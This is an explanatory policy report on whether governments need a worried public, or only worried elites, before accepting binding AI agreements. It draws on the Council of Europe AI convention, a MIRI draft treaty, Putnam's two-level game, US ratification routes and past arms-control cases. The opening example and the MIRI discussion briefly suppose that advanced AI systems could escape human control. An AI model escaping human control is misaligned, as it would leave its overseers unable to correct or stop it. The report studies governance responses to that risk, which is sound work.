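# Whether governments need a worried public, or only worried elites, before they accept binding AI agreements

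## What counts as a binding AI agreement, an elite, a public and concern

Some researchers and policy specialists want states to limit the development of advanced AI by treaty, much as they have limited nuclear weapons. It is unclear who has to be worried before governments will agree to such a treaty. For example, two governments might be considering a treaty to limit the training of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Their scientific advisers think the next generation of systems could escape human control. Their voters have heard about this but think more about rents and hospitals. Can the two governments conclude the treaty?

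The example has too little detail to answer. It includes advisers and voters but leaves out the presidents and ministers who would sign the treaty. It also omits what governments would give up under the treaty, and whether the unalarmed voters would oppose it or be indifferent. The word "conclude" is imprecise too, since years can pass between signing a treaty and being bound by it.

### Binding agreements, pledges, declarations and dialogues

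A binding AI agreement here means an accord between states that creates legal obligations to limit or control AI development or use. A voluntary pledge creates no such obligations, and often the parties are not states. The White House accord of September 2026, for example, is a set of promises by AI companies. States sign summit declarations, but these only record what they intend. In November 2026 the United Arab Emirates joined the United States and eight other countries in the San Francisco Declaration, on protecting the technology and supply chains behind AI. The National's editorial *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) welcomed the declaration and added that governments still had to turn such commitments into "coherent rules". A dialogue, such as the one the United States and China announced in September 2026, commits the parties only to talk.

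A binding agreement creates a legal obligation that makes it harder for a state to walk away, but it need not be permanent or enforced. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement. None set criteria for ending the whole treaty, though most set out how a state may withdraw. Finke also considers a cap on the computing power used to train AI, under which signatories cannot switch off each other's data centres. The main reason to comply would then be the damage to a violator's reputation.

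Two documents show how much things called AI agreements can differ. The first is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, separate from the European Union. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. The text, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius, requires parties to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, assess and reduce the risks, give people a way to complain, and report within two years of joining on what they have done.

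The convention's exceptions matter more here, because one of them covers most of what a limit on frontier development would target. Article 3 excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, which includes frontier training runs, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It also excludes national defence and frees parties from applying the convention to activities that protect their national security. The provision closest to a prohibition is Article 16, which requires parties to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses of AI but lets each party judge which uses those are. Parties can also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to them directly, while Ukraine opted for "other appropriate measures". The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024)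 states that the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI.

The other document is a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. The core of the draft is a pair of thresholds, counted in FLOP, the arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

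- above 10^24 FLOP, the coalition prohibits training;
- between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need its approval and must accept monitoring;
- below 10^22 FLOP, they are free to train as they like.

The ban would cover training runs of a size that companies had already completed by 2025, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A cap on computing alone would weaken over time, because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. The draft therefore also restricts some AI research, and it forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. The drafters concede that these restrictions would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, and cost industry and financial markets money.

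The convention has the legal form of a binding agreement but requires very little of frontier developers. The MIRI draft would require a great deal of them, but so far it binds nobody. A government might well sign the convention even if no voters were worried about AI, but that would be weak evidence that it would accept something like the MIRI draft without public concern.

### Whether a binding limit exists in December 2026

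On the public record, no binding limit on frontier development exists as of December 2026. The convention does not set one, for the reasons above, and it is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, showed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026 and one ratification, by the European Union, which is not a member state. The Council of Europe (2026) dates that ratification to 15 May. The convention enters into force at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if four more parties had ratified on 24 October, it would not have entered into force until 1 February 2027.

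Signing a treaty still has legal consequences. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article in Portfolio on the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, cites Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which obliges signatories not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose even before they ratify it. Jimoh calls the present situation "expressive hard law", meaning that the agreement has the form of a treaty but has so far served mostly as a signal. Among the possible reasons for the delay in ratification, Portfolio lists parliamentary votes and legal reviews, and governments' reluctance to limit their own options while competitors accept no similar duties, neither of which has much to do with public worry.

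The other live negotiation concerns weapons. United Nations talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Nearly 100 of the more than 120 countries wanted binding rules quickly. The United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, and the forum needs every country's consent, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). That consent rule is a veto point, a stage at which a person or body can stop an agreement. A parliamentary vote on ratification is another. Success in Geneva would have produced a binding AI agreement on the use of weapons, but it would not have limited AI training.

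Lawyers are still writing about what ought to exist. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, treat technology executives' warnings as grounds for urgent legal work between states. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that constraints on frontier development can be verified, reported and independently audited. A secret accord would not appear in this work, but it would also reveal little about the role of voters. Because there is no known limit on frontier development to study, researchers have to settle the question about public concern by argument and by comparison with other treaties.

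### Who counts as an elite

"Elites are worried" can refer to two groups. The decision-making elite consists of the heads of government, ministers, legislators and senior officials who can commit a state or block a commitment. The expert elite consists of the scientists, company heads and advisers who inform those decisions. The head of an AI company can halt a training run at her own firm, but she cannot ratify an agreement.

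Alarm among experts does not automatically reach the people with the power to sign an agreement. Scher and colleagues supply evidence of this gap, though they do not describe it in these terms. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. They also cite Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Yet Scher and colleagues judged that, as of mid-2025, the United States and China were "not sufficiently concerned" to agree to a halt.

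Finke's model assumes that signatories treat AI risk as seriously as governments treated nuclear war in the 1960s. One of his reasons is that many leading figures in AI have signed a statement making that comparison, which comes close to assuming that their concern carries over to governments. He applies the assumption only to states already willing to negotiate, which is fair in a paper about how an agreement should end but doesn't help explain how one begins.

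Legislators complicate the distinction between elite and public because they belong to the decision-making elite but, in a democracy, depend on voters for their jobs. A senator who privately fears AI but votes against a treaty because his voters dislike it is a worried member of the elite who still helps block the agreement.

### Four grades of public concern

In this report, the public means ordinary people, and public concern means their worry about AI, whether or not it changes what they do. The weakest form is an opinion given when asked, as when a voter tells a pollster that AI frightens her. Salience is how high she ranks the issue against others, and she may well put it below the price of food. Next is willingness to accept a treaty's downsides, which might include slower growth, more expensive services or a rival country catching up. Mobilisation is acting on that concern through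 votes, letters, protest, donations or organised lobbying.

People do not all move through these grades in order. A few thousand people can mobilise while the majority barely think about AI, and a large majority can back a treaty in a survey without one of them writing to a legislator. Evidence of one grade is therefore not evidence of another. Finke calls public support for limits "plausible" in countries with data, such as the United States and the United Kingdom, and notes that data elsewhere are sparse. This claim concerns the opinions people give when asked, and does not establish whether anyone would vote on the issue.

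Lack of concern is also different from opposition. Indifferent voters may let a treaty pass that they would never have demanded. If they come to see that it would harm them, on their own or through an industry campaign, they may turn against it even if they have no view on whether AI is dangerous. The two governments in the opening example could go ahead with indifferent publics, but hostile ones would make this much harder, especially if ratification needs a vote.

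### Necessary, sufficient and helpful

A condition is necessary if the result never occurs without it, and sufficient if the result always follows from it. A contributing condition makes the result more likely and may be neither. Write A for a binding AI agreement and P for public concern at some stated grade. The possibilities are then:

- P is necessary: every case of A is a case of P.
- P is sufficient: every case of P is a case of A.
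- P contributes: with other circumstances held equal, the probability of A is higher with P than without it.

If a public outcry produces no treaty, public concern is not sufficient for one, but it may still be necessary. A treaty reached without public concern shows that such concern is not necessary, though it might still have brought the treaty about sooner or made it stronger.

The claim that public concern is necessary can be strict or conditional. Strict necessity means that no binding agreement can be reached without public concern, so one clear counterexample refutes it. Conditional necessity means that public concern is needed under certain conditions, such as when the limits are costly and the organised opposition is strong. Only an agreement reached under those conditions without public concern counts against it. The conditional claim is easier to defend but also easier to abuse,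 because someone who picks the conditions afterwards can explain away any counterexample by finding something unusual about it. Researchers therefore have to record the costs and opposition in each case before looking at how the public felt.

The Council of Europe convention shows how this works. Suppose that it enters into force, and that someone can show that the publics of the ratifying states never worried about AI. Strict necessity would be false, since the convention creates legal obligations to control AI use. Conditional necessity would survive without a scratch, because the convention imposes so little on the companies and armed forces with most to lose. (Article 19 does ask parties to seek public discussion of important questions about AI "as appropriate", but consulting people does not require them to be worried.)

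Three rival claims follow, and they need exact wording.

1. Elite concern is enough. If the decision-making elites of the states that matter are worried enough, they can conclude a binding AI agreement whatever their publics think.
2. Public concern is always necessary. No binding AI agreement can be reached without it, however worried the elites are.
3. Public concern is necessary only under certain conditions, such as costly limits and strong organised opposition. Elsewhere, elite concern can be enough.

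None of these three claims makes public concern sufficient, but all of them allow that it can help. Someone who thinks elite concern is enough and someone who holds the conditional claim may predict the same outcome for an agreement that requires little sacrifice. Their predictions differ for an agreement like the MIRI draft, where the limits require large sacrifices and those who lose out are rich. "Worried enough" is also vague, and if every failure by alarmed leaders is taken to show that they were not alarmed enough, the claim about elites can't be disproved. Elites' worry therefore has to be measured by something other than whether they accept a treaty.

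### Where MIRI's own wording stands

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume substantial political will, which they define as "committed support from key decision-makers". On that definition, the public can matter only by influencing the people who decide. A year later, Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote that the will for the agreement they proposed did not yet exist, but that leaders would have it if "people, including world leaders, understood the extreme risks".

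The later phrase could mean that leaders' understanding is enough, and that "people" is only the wider group to which leaders belong. It could also mean that leaders who understand the danger still need a public that understands it too, to give them political cover for the sacrifices involved. Taken literally, the sentence means only that the will would follow if both groups understood, which is compatible with all three rival claims.

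Other passages in the draft do not settle the question. Scher and colleagues want measures ready for when "world leaders are mobilized", which leans towards elites. They also cite a public statement from late 2025 that calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in". That statement makes public support a condition for lifting the ban, not for adopting a treaty. Scher and colleagues do not say what they expect to happen if the leaders understand and the voters do not.

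## Where public opinion can stop or carry an agreement

Voters who do not share their leaders' alarm can stop an agreement at some stages and have almost no say at others. For example, the treaty the two governments are considering to limit frontier training runs has to be put on the agenda, negotiated, signed, ratified and turned into national law. Officials then have to enforce it, and later governments have to keep it.

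### From the agenda to the next government

Heads of government and senior officials decide whether to raise the subject of an agreement. Voters can elect someone who has promised to raise it, but much smaller organised groups can also influence the decision. *Domestic politics, citizen activism, and U.S. nuclear arms control policy*, a Stanford University study, examined the protests against nuclear testing under Eisenhower and Kennedy and the campaigns for a nuclear freeze and a test ban under Reagan. Citizens' movements affected American policy in every case. They sometimes created electoral pressure. They also broke up the elite consensus behind a president's policy, supplied ideas that some officials found useful, and interacted with the public diplomacy of foreign governments, especially the Soviet one. Of these mechanisms, only electoral pressure clearly depends on the wider public.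 But every case had a movement, so the study cannot show whether presidents would have negotiated without one.

Diplomats usually negotiate an agreement in private, and a minister or head of government signs it. Voters have no formal part in either stage, though negotiators try to predict how people will react once the text is public. The legislature usually decides whether to ratify the agreement, and its members want to be re-elected.

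Even after states agree to cap computing, a company that trains models may have no duty to obey the cap until its own country passes a law. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for the US Congress, explains that many American agreements bind the country internationally but can't be enforced in its courts until Congress passes legislation. Opponents who lose the ratification vote can therefore still try to block the implementing bill. Once there is a law, ministers and regulators decide how strictly to enforce it, and voters can press them to be stricter or more lenient.

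An election can bring in a government that wants to leave an AI agreement. Finke recommends requiring four months' notice of withdrawal, which is shorter than in most of the 86 international agreements he uses for comparison. A US president who took office in January and gave notice at once could take the country out of the agreement by the end of May. Finke also considers a fixed expiry date, after which the parties would vote on an extension, and warns that interested groups could organise around that date to influence the vote.

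### Putnam's two-level game

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam gives the standard account of how these domestic stages affect bargaining abroad. He describes a negotiator who plays two games at once. At Level I she bargains with the other state, and at Level II her own constituents decide whether to ratify the agreement. Both states must accept the same text, so a legislature that amends it has in effect rejected it unless the other side agrees to the change.

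Putnam uses "ratification" for any domestic decision that an agreement needs before it can take effect. This can be a Senate vote, but ratification also fails if unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund. The process need not be democratic. For example, the Japanese armed forces had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty in 1930.

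A country's win-set is the set of agreements between governments (Level I) that would win the necessary support at home (Level II). A deal is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the state with the leading AI companies would ratify any cap on training compute of 10^25 FLOP or higher, because a lower cap would hurt those companies too much. The other state would ratify any cap of 10^26 FLOP or lower, because a higher one would leave it too far behind. Any cap from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP could then pass in both countries.

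Suppose that the companies campaign against the treaty and the leading state's legislature will no longer accept a cap below 5 × 10^25. A deal is still possible, but only on terms closer to what the leading state wanted. A domestic constraint can therefore help a negotiator get better terms. During the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, for example, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. But if the campaign raises the legislature's lowest acceptable cap to 2 × 10^26, the win-sets no longer overlap and there is no treaty.

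A small win-set also makes promises less believable. A leader may mean to keep her word but be unable to get the deal ratified, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. If the other side fears this, it will want more in return for signing, or it may not bother to negotiate.

Public concern matters because people judge an agreement against what they think will happen without one. Level II constituents can only choose between the proposed text and no agreement, and the less they expect to lose from having no agreement, the fewer texts they will accept. A voter who thinks uncontrolled AI could kill her family should put up with a fairly bad treaty, while one who expects AI to be harmless has little reason to accept even a good treaty if it has any downside for her.

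Putnam expects public attention to make agreement harder in many cases. Making an issue political often brings in groups that are less worried about the talks failing, and this shrinks the win-set, the range of deals that could win approval at home. He thinks this happened on both sides of the Panama Canal talks, and he gives it as one reason why diplomats value secrecy. Woodrow Wilson sought public attention in 1919, when he toured the United States to rally support for the Treaty of Versailles, but the Senate rejected the treaty. For AI, the effect of attention would depend on whether it draws in parents frightened by the technology or investors and workers who stand to lose from a cap.

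Disagreement at home can also widen a win-set. In Putnam's example of two possible agreements, A and B, 45% of constituents would accept only A, 45% only B, and 10% either. Each agreement would get 55% against no agreement, so a negotiator could bring home whichever one the other state prefers. In AI policy, A might be a cap on training and B a set of limits on military use. This works only under majority rule. If ratification takes two-thirds, the same divided public can block both agreements.

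### Leaders who refuse, and leaders who go around the voters

Public support alone cannot conclude an agreement, because the chief negotiator can veto it. On Putnam's reading of the evidence, perhaps 80% of the American public and of the Senate favoured ratifying the Treaty of Versailles with certain reservations, which Britain and France could accept. Wilson would not accept them, and the United States never ratified the treaty. In 1999, the Senate rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty even though it was popular with voters.

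Leaders can also use an agreement to carry out policies that domestic opponents would otherwise block. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, the German chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to extra government spending that his finance ministry and central bank opposed. According to Putnam, Schmidt privately favoured the spending despite his public reluctance, and he let foreign pressure push him into it. At the same summit, Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices, a step Congress had been blocking. He then lifted them gradually by administrative action, and his domestic advisers got the painful part postponed until after the 1980 election.

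Bonn is good evidence that a worried minority inside a government can win without a worried public. But Carter already had the legal power to free oil prices. A president who wanted to stop companies from training large models might have to ask Congress for that power, and then could not delay the argument until after an election.

When leaders cannot avoid a vote, they can still bargain with the people voting. Carter's White House offered public works projects to senators undecided about the Panama treaty. *The Ratification Premium*, on the politics of arms-control ratification, argues that dovish presidents can escape domestic constraints by making deals with other elites or by shaping policy so that voters find it harder to hold anyone accountable.

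### American routes to a commitment

How much support a president needs depends on the legal form of the commitment. In American usage, a "treaty" is only one kind of binding international agreement, the kind that goes through the Senate. The table sets out the main forms as Mulligan describes them, except executive agreements made under an earlier treaty. The column on public support is an inference from the voting rules.

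| Form | Who must approve | Public support needed at the start | How a later president can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present, then the president | Broad enough to reach senators of both parties in most Senates | Alone, in modern practice, though the law is unsettled |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Both houses, through ordinary legislation | Enough for a majority coalition in each house | Alone, on the executive's view, unless the statute forbids it |
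| Sole executive agreement | The president, using constitutional powers | None in advance | Alone |
| Political commitment (not legally binding) | The president | None in advance | Alone |

If all 100 US senators are present, 34 can block a treaty. Partly for this reason, more than 90% of binding US international agreements are executive agreements. Congress can authorise one before the talks or approve it afterwards, as it did with the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). A sole executive agreement doesn't need approval from either house, but it has to rest on the president's own constitutional powers, such as the power to recognise foreign governments.

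A president could not freely choose the easiest route for an AI agreement. A federal statute generally requires a treaty or further legislation before the United States can commit to limiting its forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. Limits on military AI might well fall under it. A cap on civilian training runs is harder to classify, because the same model can write advertisements or help plan an air strike. The State Department's criteria for choosing between a treaty and an executive agreement include how far the commitment affects the nation as a whole, whether it can take effect without legislation, and what Congress prefers. A cap that changed the plans of some of the country's largest companies would be hard to present as routine.

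The 1972 interim agreement on strategic weapons between the United States and the Soviet Union is a precedent for avoiding the two-thirds Senate vote on a serious limit. Both houses of Congress approved it as a congressional-executive agreement. But the two governments meant it as a five-year stopgap while they negotiated something permanent, and the Senate has since declared, when approving several arms-control treaties, that it will consider such limits only as treaties.

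Leaving a treaty is much easier than joining one. In the nineteenth century, US presidents and Congress shared the power to end treaties. During the twentieth, presidents came to do it alone, and courts have declined to stop them. In 2020, the Justice Department claimed that Congress cannot restrict this power by law. So a treaty that took 67 senators to approve may last only until one president decides to leave it, unless leaving would do too much political damage to that president.

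Some evidence suggests that treaties nonetheless last longer. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* compared how long American agreements survived and found that treaties outlived executive agreements. Nyarko attributes this to the political difficulty of winning Senate approval, which shows a president's greater commitment. Koremenos (2019) points out in a reply that Nyarko measures durability by whether an agreement remains on the government's annual list of treaties in force. An agreement can drop off that list because it has served its purpose, as a five-year stopgap is meant to. Presidents may also reserve treaties for subjects on which both political parties already agree. The finding is therefore only weak evidence that broad support at the start helps an agreement survive.

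### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows what can happen when a president takes a route that needs little support. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China agreed to sanctions relief. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2018) describes the deal as an unsigned document of "voluntary measures" that both the Obama and Trump administrations treated as a political commitment. The deal was therefore not binding in the sense that matters here, at least between the governments that made it.

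Under a 2015 law, Congress could still pass a resolution disapproving of the deal, but the president could veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. This meant that 34 senators, the number that can block a treaty, were enough to save the deal. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to end debate on the resolution, two short of the 60 they needed, and the deal went ahead although most of the Senate opposed it.

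Donald Trump announced the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service, past practice suggested that he could leave a political commitment on his own authority. Congress had also let the president decide whether to waive many of the sanctions, so he could restore them without a new law. The one legal complication was a United Nations Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal and "calls upon" states to support it. Lawyers disagree about whether those words create a duty. The service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2018) concluded that American law allowed the president and Congress to restore the sanctions even if this broke international law.

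The legal record does not establish that the Iran nuclear deal died for lack of public support. A president who disliked the deal won an election in which voters had many other things to decide. A treaty would not have been safe from him either, given how presidents now leave treaties, and with 58 senators against it, the deal could not have passed as a treaty anyway. Obama's realistic choice was between an agreement that his successor could easily undo and no agreement. A president who is worried about AI and short of votes in the Senate might face the same choice.

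### Ratification in Britain

The British government can ratify a treaty without Parliament voting for it. Under a 2010 law, the government normally lays the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days and may then ratify it if neither house has voted against it. The elected House of Commons can keep blocking ratification by repeatedly voting against the treaty, but the House of Lords can only delay it. If the treaty requires a change in domestic law, as a cap on training runs almost certainly would, Parliament must also pass an Act.

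A prime minister with a secure majority in the Commons needs little from the opposition. In Putnam's terms, strong party discipline enlarges her win-set, the range of deals she can get approved at home. It also makes it harder for her to refuse a foreign proposal by claiming that Parliament would reject it. British voters have most of their influence through the governing party, whose MPs may rebel if they think the treaty will lose them their seats. The same discipline makes a British commitment easy to reverse, because a new government with its own majority can repeal the Act that implements the treaty and give notice of withdrawal.

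### A model of one leader's choice

A simple model helps to separate public concern from the other things a leader has to weigh. Suppose that she accepts an agreement when

L + sP ≥ O

Here L is her own concern, P is the public's concern, and O is the political damage that opponents can do to her. Salience, s, runs from 0, when the issue has no effect on how people judge her, to 1, when it has its full effect. The numbers that follow are invented. If O is larger than L, she accepts only when s is at least (O − L) / P.

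With L = 6 and O = 4, the leader accepts even if the public does not care at all. If O rises to 9, she is 3 points short, so with P = 5 she accepts only if salience reaches 3/5, or 0.6. A worried public can also make up for a leader who is barely worried. With L = 1, O = 4 and P = 5, she is again 3 points short, and salience of 0.6 is just enough. But if that leader faces opposition of 9, she refuses even at full salience, because she needs 8 points and the public can add at most 5.

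In this model, if public concern is always necessary, then for every possible agreement O is larger than L for at least one leader whose consent is essential. If elite concern is enough, L can reach O for all of these leaders, even when the opposition is strong. The conditional claim is that L reaches O for undemanding agreements but falls short for demanding ones. The model cannot be used to tell which claim is right, since nobody has measured L or O for a real agreement on frontier AI.

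The calculation also includes only one leader, whereas a treaty needs at least two, and under the American treaty route up to 67 senators must each make a similar calculation. It assumes that public concern always favours the agreement, but people who fear that a rival country will win the race may be very worried about AI and want their own side to go faster, which would make P negative. The quantities also affect each other. An advertising campaign by AI companies could raise O and lower P at once, and rising salience could mobilise opponents as well as supporters, as Putnam thinks it did over Panama.

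The model also covers only a single moment, while an agreement has to last for years. Suppose the leader with L = 6 and O = 4 signs a treaty that her voters hardly notice, then loses an election over rents and hospitals to someone with L = 1. If the opposition is still 4 and P is 5, her successor will stay in the treaty only if salience has risen to 0.6, or somewhat less if leaving would damage relations with the other signatories. A treaty signed without public concern may therefore need some to survive a change of leader.

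## The argument that elite concern is enough

Putnam thought that public attention often makes agreements harder to reach, in which case worried leaders might do better without it. The argument that elite concern is enough goes further. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A few people decide whether a state enters a security agreement.
2. Most voters pay little attention to such agreements.
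3. Voters who do form a view largely take it from leaders they trust.
4. Leaders who are convinced that AI is dangerous can therefore conclude an agreement and bring the public along.

The argument covers leaders and voters but leaves out the companies, investors and armed forces that might lose from an agreement. These groups can fight the agreement even if voters ignore it.

### Few deciders and inattentive voters

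A few people make most of the decisions until an agreement is signed. In 1949, for example, a small group of American officials and scientists argued in secret over whether to build the hydrogen bomb. But enforcing a cap on training runs would require new laws, and hundreds of legislators would have a say in those.

Voters' inattention is harder to rely on. A voter who ignores a treaty on missile silos might notice one that made the AI tools she uses at work worse or more expensive, and AI companies would have a strong incentive to tell her about it. Leaders can count on inattention mainly for agreements that hardly affect people's lives.

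### Who influences American policy

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known evidence that American governments can disregard ordinary voters. Gilens and Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a proposed policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and people at the 90th percentile, worked out where the main interest groups stood, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

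Gilens and Page found that the preferences of middle-income citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted policy when tested separately. When all three were in one model, the coefficient for middle-income citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, which is close to no effect. The coefficient was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence".

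But affluent and middle-income people mostly want the same things. Even after a correction for survey error, the correlation between their preferences is 0.78, and a regression on variables this similar can easily attribute one group's influence to the other. In the 185 cases where the two groups were on opposite sides, the middle-income group got its way 47% of the time. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien re-examined the question and found that the rich and the middle agree more than 90% of the time, and that the rich have only a small advantage when they disagree, winning 53% of the time.

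In earlier work, Gilens looked only at policies on which income groups differed, to find out which groups get their way. In a newer critique, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026), Peter Enns argues that this choice introduced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the full data disappears or reverses when researchers divide the data up.

A reader's comment under a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman gives an example. Suppose that rich and poor count equally, so that a policy's chance of adoption is the average of their support. If 30% of the poor and 70% of the rich support one policy, and the figures are reversed for another, both policies have a 50% chance. A researcher who compared only these two would see support among the poor rise from 30% to 70% with no effect on the outcome, and might conclude that the government ignores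 the poor. If she added a policy that 20% of both groups support and one that 80% of both support, she would see the influence of the poor.

In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated ..."*, Gelman (2026) accepts the methodological point but doubts that it changes the political conclusions much. He still thinks the rich have more influence. He and Enns agree that the data cannot show how much more, because the data cover roughly the top fifth or tenth of earners, not the truly rich.

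Even if Gilens and Page were entirely right, their result would give little support to the argument about AI treaties. Someone at the 90th percentile of income is more likely to be a well-paid professional than a minister. A government that follows the affluent is still constrained by people outside it, so the result does not show that a worried president can do as she likes. Their finding that interest groups influence policy counts against the argument, since AI companies could use that influence to block a treaty.

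In American surveys spanning three decades, policymakers' foreign policy preferences most consistently followed those of internationally oriented business leaders, and then those of experts. The general public seems to have had much less effect, except under particular conditions. This supports the idea that leaders can act without the public, but also suggests that worried scientists would be at a disadvantage if business leaders disagreed with them.

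### Whether voters follow their leaders

Page and Jacobs, in *A Disconnect Between Foreign Policymakers and the Public*, found many substantial gaps between the views of American decision makers and the public over 30 years, with no tendency to narrow. The gaps should have narrowed if voters took their opinions on foreign policy from leaders, so leaders often failed to persuade the public. Their persistence also suggests that leaders often didn't need the public's agreement.

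Alexandra Guisinger and Elizabeth Saunders, in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (2017), studied when messages from elites change opinions on international issues. They found that the effect depends on what people already think. When an issue already divides Democrats and Republicans, the messenger's party matters. When it doesn't, the content of the message can move people more or less regardless of who delivers it. If most people already agree with the message, there are few opinions left for it to change.

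This makes timing important for AI agreements. Before the parties take sides, a warning from scientists and officials might persuade voters in both. Once one party has backed a treaty and the other has attacked it, a president can probably still win over her own supporters, but she will usually also need senators from the other party to approve it.

### The experts behind nuclear arms control

Perhaps the best historical case for the elite argument comes from Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992). It describes how a small group of American strategists and scientists worked out the modern idea of nuclear arms control in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Many of them were at Harvard, MIT and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the air force. Adler calls the group an "epistemic community", a network of professionals whose recognised expertise gives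 them authority on a policy question.

They argued that enemies could share an interest in limiting weapons, because each side would be safer if neither had a reason to strike first. By this reasoning, even missile defences could be dangerous, since a rival that feared losing its ability to retaliate might build more missiles or strike early. Members of the group advised the Kennedy administration or joined it. Some also argued the point with Soviet scientists, for example at the Pugwash conferences, which brought together researchers from both blocs. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited missile defences.

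In Adler's account, an expert elite took more than a decade to persuade the decision-making elites of two hostile states. He does not claim that the experts did it alone, since politicians selected the ideas that suited them. Public opposition also helped to make missile defence easier to bargain away. In 1968 and 1969, residents of several American cities and suburbs protested against plans to put nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes, and in 1969 the Senate came within one vote of stopping the missile-defence programme.

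AI researchers would also have a harder task than the nuclear strategists did. According to a study of early nuclear diplomacy excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, states controlled and funded nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies develop most AI. The strategists had to persuade governments to limit their own weapons, but AI researchers would have to persuade them to restrain some of their countries' richest companies, which employ many of the leading researchers.

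### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, although no treaty required it to. He had ordered a review of the programme earlier that year. Officials and scientific advisers, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, argued that the weapons were unpredictable in battle and added little for a country with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were also cheap enough for poorer states to copy, so the United States stood to gain if everyone gave them up.

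Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union at first insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time, but dropped this demand in 1971. In April 1972, states began signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. The US Senate approved it unanimously in 1974.

There was some public pressure. In 1968, thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah after a nerve agent trial, which led to press coverage and congressional hearings. Thousands of scientists had already petitioned the government over chemical and biological weapons, and opponents of the war in Vietnam objected to the use of tear gas and herbicides there. But most of the anger was about chemical weapons, which Nixon did not give up in the same way as biological ones. Germ warfare was never an important election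 issue, so keeping the programme risked some embarrassment for Nixon but was unlikely to threaten his presidency.

### Blinding lasers

In October 1995, states meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol that bans laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross had been working on the issue since the 1980s, and the Red Cross had consulted eye specialists, lawyers and military experts. That year, the campaign group Human Rights Watch publicised American laser programmes, and some members of Congress and veterans' organisations called for a ban. The US Defense Department had resisted a ban but changed its position weeks before the protocol was adopted.

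Most people had probably never heard of blinding lasers, and there was little public concern about them and no mass movement against them. A few organisations outside government had to push the Pentagon, so government insiders were not responsible for the whole result.

Neither treaty is about AI, but together they undermine the general rule behind strict necessity, that states accept binding limits only when the public is worried. The rule fails if "worried" means that the issue was salient to voters or that they mobilised in large numbers. It might hold if "worried" means only that people disliked the weapons when asked, since few people in any country would have told a pollster that they approved of germ warfare. But that condition is so weak that a worried leader could nearly always meet it.

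### What the governments gave up

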